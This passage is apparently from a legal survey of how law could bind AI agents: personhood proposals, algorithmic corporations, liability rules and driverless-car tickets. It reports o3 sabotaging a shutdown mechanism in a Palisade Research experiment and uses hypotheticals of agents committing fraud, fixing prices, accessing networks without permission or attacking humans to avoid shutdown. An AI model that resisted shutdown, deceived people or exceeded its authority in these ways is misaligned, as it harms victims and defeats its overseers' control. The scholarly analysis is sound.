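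Lawrence Solum considered both kinds in his 1992 article, asking whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing money for other people, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. One objection to an AI trustee is that it could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, but Solum thought insurance might solve this. He was more tentative about constitutional rights, but he did not think being non-human was enough to rule them out. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, quotes his worry that denying AI systems rights on that ground would be "akin to American slave owners" denying rights to slaves. The essay objects that people use the same story of moral progress to argue for personhood for almost anything, including trees. This is a fair criticism of the analogy with slavery, but it does not affect the case for an AI trustee.

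In their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Samir Chopra and Laurence White wrote mainly about contracts. They wanted the law to treat programs as legal agents, so that a company would not always be bound by a program's absurd mistakes, just as it is not always bound by an employee's unauthorised deals. They saw personhood as a possible further step for systems that could understand legal obligations and control money.

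In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar step for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which might in the long run become "electronic persons" that had to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. They objected, among other things, that a company has humans who represent and direct it, and a robot might not. The Commission never proposed the new status, and by 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to sue the people and companies behind an AI system. According to AIhub, a website about AI research, that directive "has been withdrawn entirely".

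Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give highly capable AI systems private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, mainly to protect humans. If an AI system has goals that people dislike, people have a reason to switch it off, and the AI has a reason to disable them first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Trade can change this because an attack would end the trade and its future gains. Suppose an attack would gain the AI $5 million once, while trade brings in $1 million a year. The AI does better by trading if it expects the trade to last more than five years, but it can rely on the trade only if it can own what it earns and enforce its contracts.

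An AI system that owns property also has something a court can take away, so on this argument rights make duties more effective. O'Keefe and colleagues instead want to impose duties first and leave rights for later. Salib and Goldstein's argument is weakest for an AI system powerful enough to take what it would otherwise have to buy.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) defines a person as anything to which a society gives a bundle of rights and responsibilities, and the bundle can differ between kinds of entity. The paper's slogan for AI systems includes "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that a court could punish an AI system that had no right to vote. On this view, O'Keefe's legal actor would already be a person, with a very small bundle.

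Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms somebody, there may be no human to sue. They would let a court act against the agent itself, as courts do with ships, by seizing its money or "arresting" its software. They argue that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not be enough, because sponsors die or hide behind anonymous companies.

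For cases where a sponsor can be found, they suggest borrowing from Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to its value. Similarly, the law could require an AI agent to have money or insurance set aside. If the espresso-machine agent had such a fund, the retired teacher could get her $4,000 back even though her claim was against software.

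### What counts as one AI?

A law that makes an AI a person, or only a legal actor, has to define "an AI". The term could mean a model, a running copy of the model, a group of copies that work together, or a product that combines several models.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. You let an AI agent improve your home internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults a model from another company and sends cheaper models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell you that your home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody will admit to controlling the copy that approved the connection.

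Arbel and colleagues distinguish two identity problems. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's act to a responsible human. "Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. They think thin identity is not enough, because even careful humans may be unable to predict what their agents will do. When a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law punishes the assistant and sometimes also holds the employer liable, because the assistant is best placed to prevent the attack.

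They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and leave Betty free to commit more. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent. (A Brazilian court once did something like this in a paternity case. A DNA test could not tell which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.)

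The test is clear in theory but hard to apply, because it requires knowing the copies' goals. Two copies can behave alike for different reasons, and researchers cannot yet reliably read goals from a model's internal workings. A system can also change gradually as its developer updates the model and the system accumulates memories, with no obvious point at which it becomes a new agent.

Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. This is possible, but the warning also made shutdown sound more serious, and a model might react to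 that without caring about copies.

### A thousand copies and one price

Suppose 1,000 competing shops sell espresso machines, and each uses a copy of the same model to set its prices. The copies exchange messages and settle on $900, $200 more than the shops charged before. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and price-fixing by competitors is the standard example. But an agreement needs at least two parties, so a single company with 1,000 branches may charge $900 at all of them.

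The customers pay an extra $200 whether each copy is a separate person or the model is one person. In the first case, 1,000 persons have fixed a price, but in the second, one person has made a single decision, so there is no agreement.

Under the twins test, the copies are separate agents and have made an agreement if each would undercut the others whenever this helped its own shop. If they care only about the shops' combined profit, they are one agent. This makes sense for choosing whom to punish, because a fine on one copy would not matter to the others while total profits stayed high. But it works badly for antitrust law, because the copies least likely to compete with each other could not be guilty of conspiring.

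A court would probably do better to count the shops rather than the AIs. In American Needle v. National Football League (2010), the Supreme Court held that football teams were still separate actors when they licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, because each team was an independently owned business with its own interests. By the same reasoning, the 1,000 shops are separate actors, however many AIs there are.

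That still does not prove that the shops agreed to anything. If no shopkeeper knew about the messages, the agreement existed only among the copies, and a court would have to decide whether to attribute it to the shops. The court could hold the copies directly liable if each copy were a legal person, but not if the model were the legal person instead.

Whether the copies count as one legal person or several would matter less if they never communicated. They might all choose $900 because they reason in the same way from the same market data. American courts do not treat matching prices alone as an agreement, even when the competitors are clearly separate.

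### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company instead of trying to discover the right units in advance. Humans would own this algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", and AI agents would run it. The A-corp would be the legal person, and its AI agents would have no legal status of their own.

To form an A-corp, the human owners would register it and disclose their identities. Any later change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. The A-corp would receive a unique number and a secret digital key, which the owners would give to an AI manager. Whoever held the key could act for the A-corp. The manager could also issue limited permissions, for example to let one copy of itself inspect a network and another spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers could check these permissions against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

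The A-corp could hold money, stock and contracts in its own name and, most importantly, pay for the computing power an AI agent needs to run. It could sue and be sued. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, but a court could make them pay more if they had used the A-corp to commit fraud or given it too little money for its business. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a separate plan for registering AI agents that also combines limited liability with this kind of exception.

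Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for expecting A-corps to become coherent agents without anyone having to inspect the goals of the AI systems inside them.

One argument is that the AI manager needs the A-corp's resources to achieve its goals, so it will be careful whom it trusts with them. In one example, a copy of Claude controls an A-corp and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy wants to book a flight to Copenhagen and asks for permission to spend the A-corp's money. The Istanbul copy might at first let the other copy only look up taxi prices, and give it more authority only after learning that their goals were compatible. The manager also has a reason to obey the law, because any damages would come out of the same resources.

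The other reason is that managers who choose badly will not last. If copies with conflicting goals control an A-corp, each will rush to spend the A-corp's money before the others do, until none is left to buy computing power. The A-corps that survive will tend to be those whose agents work together.

This is a prediction based on economic theory, and nobody has yet observed an A-corp. The money ultimately belongs to the human owners, a weakness that Arbel and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. An owner could withdraw all of it and close the company, so an AI manager with other goals would have less reason to protect the money. They reply that owners of a successful A-corp might let its AI agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Selection by bankruptcy also favours whatever keeps an A-corp solvent, which could include undetected fraud. This selection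 works only after some A-corps have failed, possibly leaving victims they cannot pay.

The A-corp would help the teacher if the agent had used it to sell her the machines. The wire-fraud statute already covers companies, and Arbel and colleagues would treat anything an AI agent does under the A-corp's identity as the A-corp's act. She could sue the A-corp and collect from the $100,000 its owner had invested.

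But suppose the agent sent the email from an ordinary account without using the A-corp's key. Arbel and colleagues write that without the digital certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". The agent has no legal identity outside the A-corp, so the Law-Grounding Problem returns for the acts that an agent would have most reason to hide. They propose that the law should eventually require AI agents to show their credentials and businesses to check them. That could stop a bank from taking a payment for an unregistered agent, but it would be less useful to a retired teacher who did not know she was dealing with an AI.

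A-corps would make the price-fixing case easier. If each shop's copy ran a separate A-corp and agreed to the price under its A-corp's credentials, 1,000 registered companies would have made an agreement. The court would not need to know whether the copies had a shared goal or separate ones.

### Companies that software can already run

American law already lets software run a company to some extent. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but the owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can decide in a private agreement how it will make decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that this agreement could require the LLC to do whatever a piece of software decides. He thinks the owners could then leave, so that the LLC had no human members. State laws commonly dissolve an LLC that stays without members, often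 after 90 days, and it is uncertain whether the founders can avoid this by agreement.

Wyoming and Tennessee go further and recognise companies called decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members can govern them through software, usually on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues think the A-corp is a small step from these laws, but they would not use a blockchain for it because people often use blockchains to stay anonymous.

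An AI-run LLC is a legal person, so it has a duty not to commit wire fraud. But its victims might not be able to find the people behind it. Delaware does not require an LLC's formation document to name its owners, and the federal rule requiring companies to report their real owners now exempts those formed in the United States. It is also unclear when the AI agent's acts would count as the LLC's own, since the company might have no managers or employees whose conduct a court could attribute to it.

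The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that a properly registered company would make crime by AI agents easier to detect. Both could be right, since LoPucki's fear is most plausible for companies with hidden owners, and A-corps are meant to replace those companies.

Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, would leave more control with the owners, who would approve certain decisions, bind the AI manager by contract to duties like those human managers owe, and keep the power to remove it. Unlike Arbel and colleagues, Rhee thinks an AI manager would itself have to be capable of being a legal person.

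Argentina may test some of these ideas. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the inventors of the A-corp, reports that on 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay for the harm its agents cause. The bill has no registry of keys and does not require the owners to identify themselves, so a victim might not know which company to sue. However, Mentat, a website that covered the debate, reports that the investment bill the government filed contains no such company and that the idea appears only in a newspaper article by President Javier Milei. The two accounts may concern different bills.

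The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked Milei's plan, warning that legal personhood would give AI systems access to the financial and political system. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* reports that Harari also asked what anyone could do to an entity that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. An A-corp would have money to lose, which partly answers that question, but it does little to address Harari's political worry. An A-corp that obeyed every law could still become rich and spend its money on political advertising.

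### Humans behind the non-human persons

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* reproduces the abstract of a 2026 paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. She argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. She writes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge.

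The history largely supports her. In India, a Hindu idol can own a temple's land, but a human manager looks after the land and normally goes to court for the idol. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed two people to speak for it. In the same year, an Indian court declared the Ganges a legal person and named several officials as its guardians. The state government appealed, partly because it was unclear whether the officials would have to pay for flood damage, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

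Rajagopalan divides AI agents into those that one company both builds and uses, those whose developer and user are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or user. She tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and product liability, and finds that all five fail for the third group. Personhood alone would not help, because it would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". The victim could name the agent as a defendant, but nobody would answer the lawsuit, pay the damages or stop the agent.

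This is a strong objection to simply adding AI agents to the Dictionary Act. It is less effective against the proposal by Leibo and colleagues, which would require agents to hold assets and would let courts shut them down. An AI agent might also be able to answer a lawsuit itself, whereas past non-human persons such as rivers and idols needed human representatives partly because they could not.

Rajagopalan's alternative borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and suspension. Several of these also appear in the A-corp plan, and both proposals would make it possible to trace an AI agent to a known human. The main difference is that an A-corp could itself be guilty of fraud, whereas Rajagopalan wants to find somebody responsible, which does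 not require the AI to be a wrongdoer.

Both plans depend on stopping agents that never register. Pearson proposes rules for agents with no identifiable owner, and Broughel points out in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that these rules would in practice apply to everyone who deals with such an agent. A payment company or a seller of computing power would be liable if it served an agent that had not registered and had no capital. This could work, because even an ownerless agent has to buy computing power from someone. But it would place the legal duty on the seller and still leave the agent with none.

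### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have already passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. A 2023 North Dakota law excludes AI from the state's general definition of "person". Idaho's 2022 law says that AI shall not be granted personhood, and Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising it. The Idaho and Utah laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so AI was probably not their main target.

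These laws would make it very hard for a state court to hold that an old statute about "persons" applies to AI agents, but they probably do not prevent a legislature from giving AI agents duties without rights. North Dakota, for instance, could prohibit AI agents from obtaining money by deception without calling them persons. A court in Idaho or Utah would have to decide whether such a duty amounted to personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues would say that it does not, and most judges would probably agree, since "personhood" usually suggests rights as well.

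Ohio's House Bill 469 is broader. It says that no AI system shall have "the status of person or any form of legal personhood", as quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. Since Visa Kurki counts legal responsibility as an element of personhood, an opponent could argue that "any form" also covers a legal actor. As introduced in 2025, the bill would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. These bans would rule out A-corps in Ohio, even though the legal person in an A-corp is the company, not the AI.

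None of these measures could permanently prevent AI agents from having duties, because a state legislature can change its own statutes and Congress can impose duties under federal law regardless of state law.

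## Can the law bind only the people behind the AI?

A simpler answer to the Law-Grounding Problem is that the law never needs to treat an AI system as a lawbreaker. On this view, humans and companies hold every legal duty, and AI agents are things they use. A court deciding who is responsible for the espresso-machine email should look for a person who did something wrong, or who should pay even without having done wrong.

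Binding only the people behind the AI is close to how the law works now. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame for what AI systems do, describes AI as "mere property" that bears no duties and therefore incurs no direct liability. In 2022, for example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. The airline refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to a tribunal in British Columbia. Desai and Riedl recount that Air Canada suggested the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this submission "remarkable", according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and rejected it. It found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it did not have to ask whether the chatbot had broken any law. It ordered the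 airline to pay Moffatt about C$800.

Desai and Riedl treat Air Canada's argument as a warning against AI personhood. They think equating software with a human agent could eventually give the software rights and liability shields, and that companies could then escape accountability by relying on it more. Air Canada's argument failed, but no law then recognised chatbots as separate entities, and the argument might do better under a law that did.

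### Fault in making or using the agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, defend the view that only humans and their organisations are responsible. They compare AI programs to agents that create risks but have no intentions, and they describe humans as "always the real parties in interest". They give three grounds on which a person could be liable:

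- Someone who uses an AI agent answers for what it does on their behalf, much as an employer answers for an employee.
- Someone who carelessly designs, trains or supervises an AI system is liable for the harm this causes.
- Someone who hosts an AI system for others to use has to make it reasonably safe.

The second and third grounds concern a person's own fault, so they do not require the AI to have done anything unlawful. Suppose a user asks a language model to list the crimes of a man who has committed none, and the model invents some. Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. Its developer should have chosen the training data carefully, filtered harmful output, tested the model and kept it up to date. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse careless design.

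These claims can be hard to prove. Ayres and Balkin mention Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. The retired teacher would probably face the same difficulty.

For laws that require intent, Ayres and Balkin also propose that courts either presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions or require the people behind it to act reasonably, whatever anyone intended. They argue that liability usually depends on a defendant's actual state of mind because this protects human freedom. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), for instance, the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for his online messages had some awareness of how threatening they were, because people who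 fear prosecution for an innocent remark may say nothing at all. Software does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

But the people who would pay damages for the software's mistakes can be afraid. A newspaper that risked a negligence claim over every sentence its AI agent wrote about a senator might stop using the agent for political news. Ayres and Balkin reply that defamation law does not protect a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear him. That is true, but present law does protect a newspaper that is careless rather than malicious when it writes about senators.

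Relying on human fault also changes which wrong was committed. If the developer should have tested its agent better, the developer was negligent, and nobody committed fraud. The negligence happened before the agent emailed the teacher. A law-following agent that looked for a rule against sending the email would find only a rule about testing, which its developer had already broken.

### Paying without fault

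Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful. A tiger has no legal duty to leave visitors alone, but its keeper generally has to compensate a visitor it mauls, even if the keeper locked the cage. A similar rule for AI agents would avoid the Law-Grounding Problem, because liability would not depend on whether the agent had violated a law.

It is difficult to decide which harms should count. A mauling is easy to recognise, but an agent that sells better espresso machines at a lower price also costs its rivals money. A strict rule for financial losses would need some way to distinguish the rivals' loss from the teacher's. The obvious way is to ask whether the agent's conduct was fraudulent, which is the question strict liability was supposed to avoid.

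Legislators may also be reluctant to make the rule fully strict. Ayres and Balkin cite the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind for certain violations of securities law, but it excused anyone who "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. That exception makes the rule closer to negligence, though the company has to prove it was careful.

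### Contracts made by electronic agents

Contract law covered autonomous software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a human reviewing each step. Under Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin quote, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Under E-SIGN, a federal statute from 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not specify when an action is attributable to a person.

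Under these statutes, a contract made through electronic agents is between the people or companies that use the programs. Although the program is called an agent, it has no duties and is not a party to the contract.

This may be enough for the teacher. The email made her an offer, and she accepted it by paying the deposit. If the offer binds the principal, he has promised to deliver machines that do not exist, and he is the one who breached the contract. She could also cancel the contract, because American law generally allows this when an important false statement led someone to agree, even if whoever made the statement believed it. Either way, she should get her $4,000 back without proving that the agent did anything illegal.

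She might not even have to sue. Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that card companies can already reverse a payment when a seller does not honour a deal. Some businesses also voluntarily accept the cost of their software's mistakes. Desai and Riedl's later article describes an entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices after their AI tools quoted them to customers.

Contract law is much less useful to someone who never made a deal. If the agent had guessed the teacher's bank password, or told her that a rival shop sold stolen goods, neither she nor the rival would have a contract to enforce. They would need tort law. Its most familiar rule for people who act through others is respondeat superior.

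### An employee who owes no duties

The legal scholar Anat Lior has argued that courts should treat an AI system's user somewhat like an employer. An employer can have to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. To apply this rule to AI, a court would first have to decide who counts as the employer. According to the summary of Lior's view in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the court should consider how involved a person was, what power they had to supervise the AI agent, and whether they could directly control its actions.

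In the espresso-machine case, these criteria point to more than one person. The principal chose the task and could have read the agent's emails. The developer shaped the agent's behaviour in training and may be able to shut it down remotely. A court might reasonably hold both responsible, as courts sometimes do when one company lends a worker to another.

The court would also have to define the agent's job. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the example of a mover you hire who stops to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket and hits somebody's car. Your liability depends on whether the stop was part of the work, and courts have decided many such cases. The post suggests that users should answer for what their AI agents do, including crimes, unless an agent "wildly violates the scope" of its employment. The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the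 user's own request would define that scope.

This exception could excuse the user when the harm is greatest. In another of the post's examples, an agent that has to book a flight kidnaps the son of an airline's chief executive and demands tickets as ransom. No user agreement allows that, so the user would presumably escape liability, and the family would need a claim against the developer. According to the post, the developer may be liable in some disputes, and courts will work out when.

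Even if the court settles who the employer is and what the job was, respondeat superior applies only if the employee committed a tort, as O'Keefe points out. If a delivery driver is as careful as anyone could be and still hits a child who runs into the road, the driver has committed no tort, and the employer owes nothing under this rule. An AI agent that owes no duties can never commit a tort, so its principal would never have to pay under the rule, however dishonest the agent was. Kolt quotes a similar objection, that the agency relationship "presumes an underlying responsibility on the part of the AI system itself".

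The absence of a tort is a different problem from the inability to sue the employee who committed one. In Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co. (1928), a man driving for his employer negligently injured his wife. New York law did not let her sue her husband, and the employer argued that it should be immune too. Judge Benjamin Cardozo disagreed because the husband's driving was unlawful even though his wife could not recover from him. Cardozo's reasoning shows that it need not matter that an AI agent cannot usefully be a defendant. But he relied on the husband's unlawful act, and the AI agent has not committed one.

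### Ways round the missing tort

The easiest repair is to hold the principal liable whenever a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort. This is the Fictive Approach again, and O'Keefe accepts that it is an option. He prefers to give AI agents real duties because respondeat superior would then apply without this change to the law. That advantage seems small, because a legislature could add the comparison to respondeat superior in one sentence, whereas under the Actual Approach it would have to create a new kind of legal entity and decide which duties that entity has.

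Desai and Riedl would probably still object. They criticise Ayres and Balkin for anthropomorphising software by asking it not to be negligent. But a court can use the comparison to decide what the principal owes the teacher without believing the agent resembles a person in any other way. Ayres and Balkin also say that the responsible actors are human.

Another solution is to attribute the agent's act, rather than a tort, to the company. The English judge Alfred Denning explained all employers' liability this way. In Broom v. Morgan (1953), another case about a wife injured by her husband's negligence at work, he said the employer was liable for its own failure to see that the work was done carefully. The House of Lords rejected this theory in 1956, but a legislature can adopt it for a particular purpose. The Elkins Act did so by making an employee's illegal rebate the railroad's own act,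 and some states' traffic laws now do something similar for driverless cars. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue more generally in *The Phantom Agent* that attribution achieves in practice what AI personhood would.

If sending the email counts as the principal's act, the agent no longer needs a duty, because the principal has one. But the principal did not know the statement was false, so "sending" it was not fraud. For the teacher to win a fraud claim, the law would have to attribute to the principal what the agent knew as well as what it did. Attribution works better for wrongs that do not depend on a mental state. A company whose agent cuts down a neighbour's tree has trespassed, even if everyone involved thought the tree was on the company's land.

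The third possibility is to rely on the company's own negligence, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case. Comparing the agent to an employee can weaken this argument, because some American courts allow a claim for negligent supervision only if the employee committed a tort. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so a claim that the developer supervised it badly could fail for lack of a tort. The lawyer would do better to argue that the agent is a badly designed product. But neither claim helps if the developer and the principal were both careful, and an agent may do things that careful people did not foresee.

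Riedl and Desai point out that replacing an employee with software also removes the employee's personal liability. If you authorise a human agent to spend $100 on a delivery and she spends $150, she may owe you the other $50, and a seller who loses money because she exceeded her authority can sue her. This liability gives her a reason to stay within her instructions. An AI agent cannot pay anyone, so the law can discourage its mistakes only by putting pressure on the people who build and use it.

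### Following a treaty that binds only states

International law never had a missing-tort problem of this kind. When soldiers illegally cross a border, the law treats the crossing as their state's act, so the state violates its treaties. The soldiers are not parties to those treaties, and the state is in violation whether or not they have treaty duties of their own.

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi apply this model to AI agents that states deploy. The agents would carry out their instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. For example, two rival states might agree that their agents will not attack each other's power grids. If an official ordered such an attack, the agent would refuse. This could help states trust each other, because the usual way to check compliance, inspecting the other side's systems, may reveal its secrets.

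Unlike O'Keefe and colleagues, Maas and Olasunkanmi decline to make AI agents legal actors. They treat the text of the treaty as a design constraint, similar to the specifications that AI companies write for their models. An agent would follow the treaty only in a "thin, functional sense", checking whether a plan complies with the text without owing anyone a duty to comply. It would also have to give weight to legality for its own sake. If it considered only how a violation might harm its state, it would still be an AI henchman.

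An agent can compare a plan with a text without having a duty itself, but the text has to cover what the agent does. Suppose the treaty says that neither state shall attack the other's power grid. If the agent's acts do not count as its state's acts, then neither state has attacked when the agent shuts down the other state's grid, and the agent could correctly conclude that the treaty permits the shutdown.

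Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise this loophole. They worry that a sophisticated agent might reason that it is not a subject of international law, that it is not acting as part of its state, and that its designers never told it to follow any domestic law that implements the treaty. Companies are in a similar position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which binds them only through national legislation. The simplest solution is for states to write into the treaty that it covers their AI agents. A more general solution is to establish that the agents' acts are acts of the state.

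So an agent can follow a law that does not bind it, as long as the law binds a person and the agent's acts can put that person in breach. This avoids the Law-Grounding Problem without a fictional human or a new legal status. It depends entirely on attributing the agent's acts to that person, and the rules for attribution in this area are unusually detailed.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not binding, but courts widely treat them as a statement of existing law. Several could apply to AI agents:

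- Under Articles 4 and 5, a state is responsible for its own organs and for bodies that it empowers to exercise governmental authority. Article 7 extends this to cases where they disobey instructions.
- Under Article 8, it is responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- Under Article 11, it is responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

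These rules generally do not depend on what the person who acted was thinking, so they are easier to apply to software than the law of fraud is.

States could bring AI agents under Articles 4 and 5 by making them legal persons in domestic law, but Maas and Olasunkanmi think this is unnecessary. They argue that an agent that runs on a state's computers and follows that state's prompts is completely dependent on the state or under its effective control.

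In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the case that established these tests, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the United States had not controlled the particular operations. A state whose AI agent chose its own target could also argue that it had not controlled the operation. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that a state controls a militia only by threatening to withdraw support, whereas it can stop software while it is running. This is a real difference, but being able to stop an attack is not the same as directing it, and a state may not have time to stop an attack that takes four seconds.

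Another difficulty is that, under the Commission's own commentary, nothing counts as a state's act without "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some scholars conclude that AI agents cannot be state agents under current law. Maas and Olasunkanmi emphasise the word "some" and think a human deploying or prompting the agent may be enough. The wording allows this reading, although the drafters probably only meant that a state cannot act without people. States that want to rely on treaty-following agents would be wise to settle the question in the treaty.

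The method would not extend as directly to private agents, because companies cannot make treaties. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could promise to regulate private agents through national law, or accept responsibility for every AI agent operating from their territory. Within one country, a legislature could declare that an AI agent's acts count as those of the person who deploys it. Developers could then tell their agents to refuse anything that would put that person in breach of the law. To stop the espresso-machine email, the declaration would also have to count the agent's knowledge as that person's.

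### Limits of liability

Holding people liable works only if there is a person to hold liable. In an abstract reproduced on Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan doubts that this approach works for agents with no identifiable human in charge. In other cases, everyone knows who is behind the agent and the law still does little.

Cases against governments show most clearly the problem with binding only the people behind an AI. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the wrongful acts of "any employee of the Government". An AI agent is not an employee, so a victim would have to find a human official who was negligent in choosing or supervising it. The Act also excludes claims about officials' discretionary policy decisions, which might include a decision to use AI agents.

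Cities are easier to sue than states, but solving the missing-tort problem would not help much against cities either. In Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is not liable under Section 1983 merely because it employs someone who violated a person's rights. The violation has to result from the city's own policy or custom. A victim could argue that deploying an AI agent across a police department is a policy. That argument might succeed if the agent routinely broke the law, but probably not if it did so only once.

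Private companies do not have these immunities but usually have insurance. If an insurer repays the teacher, the developer has less reason to prevent the next fraud unless its premiums depend on how its agents behave. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that insurers can make developers more careful only by pricing the risks accurately or actively helping to reduce them. Some insurers now sell policies for AI, but it is unclear whether they will be able to collect the data they need. This weakness is a reason to build agents that refuse to commit fraud, whoever owes the duty. It does not favour the Actual Approach, because developers would still pay most of the damages, and could still insure against them, if AI agents had duties of their own.

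The objection that a principal should not be fully liable for what a much more culpable agent does is not very strong when it comes to compensation. Employers already pay for frauds they did not order or know about, and in the espresso-machine case the principal has the teacher's money.

The objection to binding only the people behind an AI is stronger for punishment. Many American courts will not award punitive damages against an employer unless a manager authorised or approved the employee's conduct, and imprisoning someone for a lie he never told would be even worse. When a human salesman lies, the law can punish him and spare his employer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a new company with AI agents and does not oversee them. If the agents win customers by fraud, the founder may have to repay everyone, but there may be nobody to convict.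 A legislature could make it a crime to run a business this way, but the founder's offence would then be failing to supervise, and he would have committed it even if the agents had been honest.

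## How have traffic laws dealt with cars that have no driver?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them and found nobody behind the wheel. The taxi was a self-driving car belonging to Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. Newsday (2025) reported that the officers did not write a ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

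According to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, a police sergeant explained that California officers could cite only human drivers for moving violations. The rule makes sense for ordinary cars because it punishes the person who made the illegal turn, not the friend who lent them the car. But the Waymo had no driver, so the police had nobody to ticket for its U-turn, which is a small-scale example of the Law-Grounding Problem.

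The gap may have been partly a matter of interpretation. When nobody sits in the driver's seat, California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous car as the person who causes the technology to engage, and a company can be a "person" under the code. The police could perhaps have argued that Waymo was the operator. (So, arguably, was any passenger who had pressed the start button.)

Parking tickets don't depend on identifying a driver. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (Popular Science) explains that they go to the car's registered owner, whoever parked it. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 each. The fines do not seem to have deterred Waymo much, since it received almost as many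 tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, although it was also running more cars.

### Software as the driver

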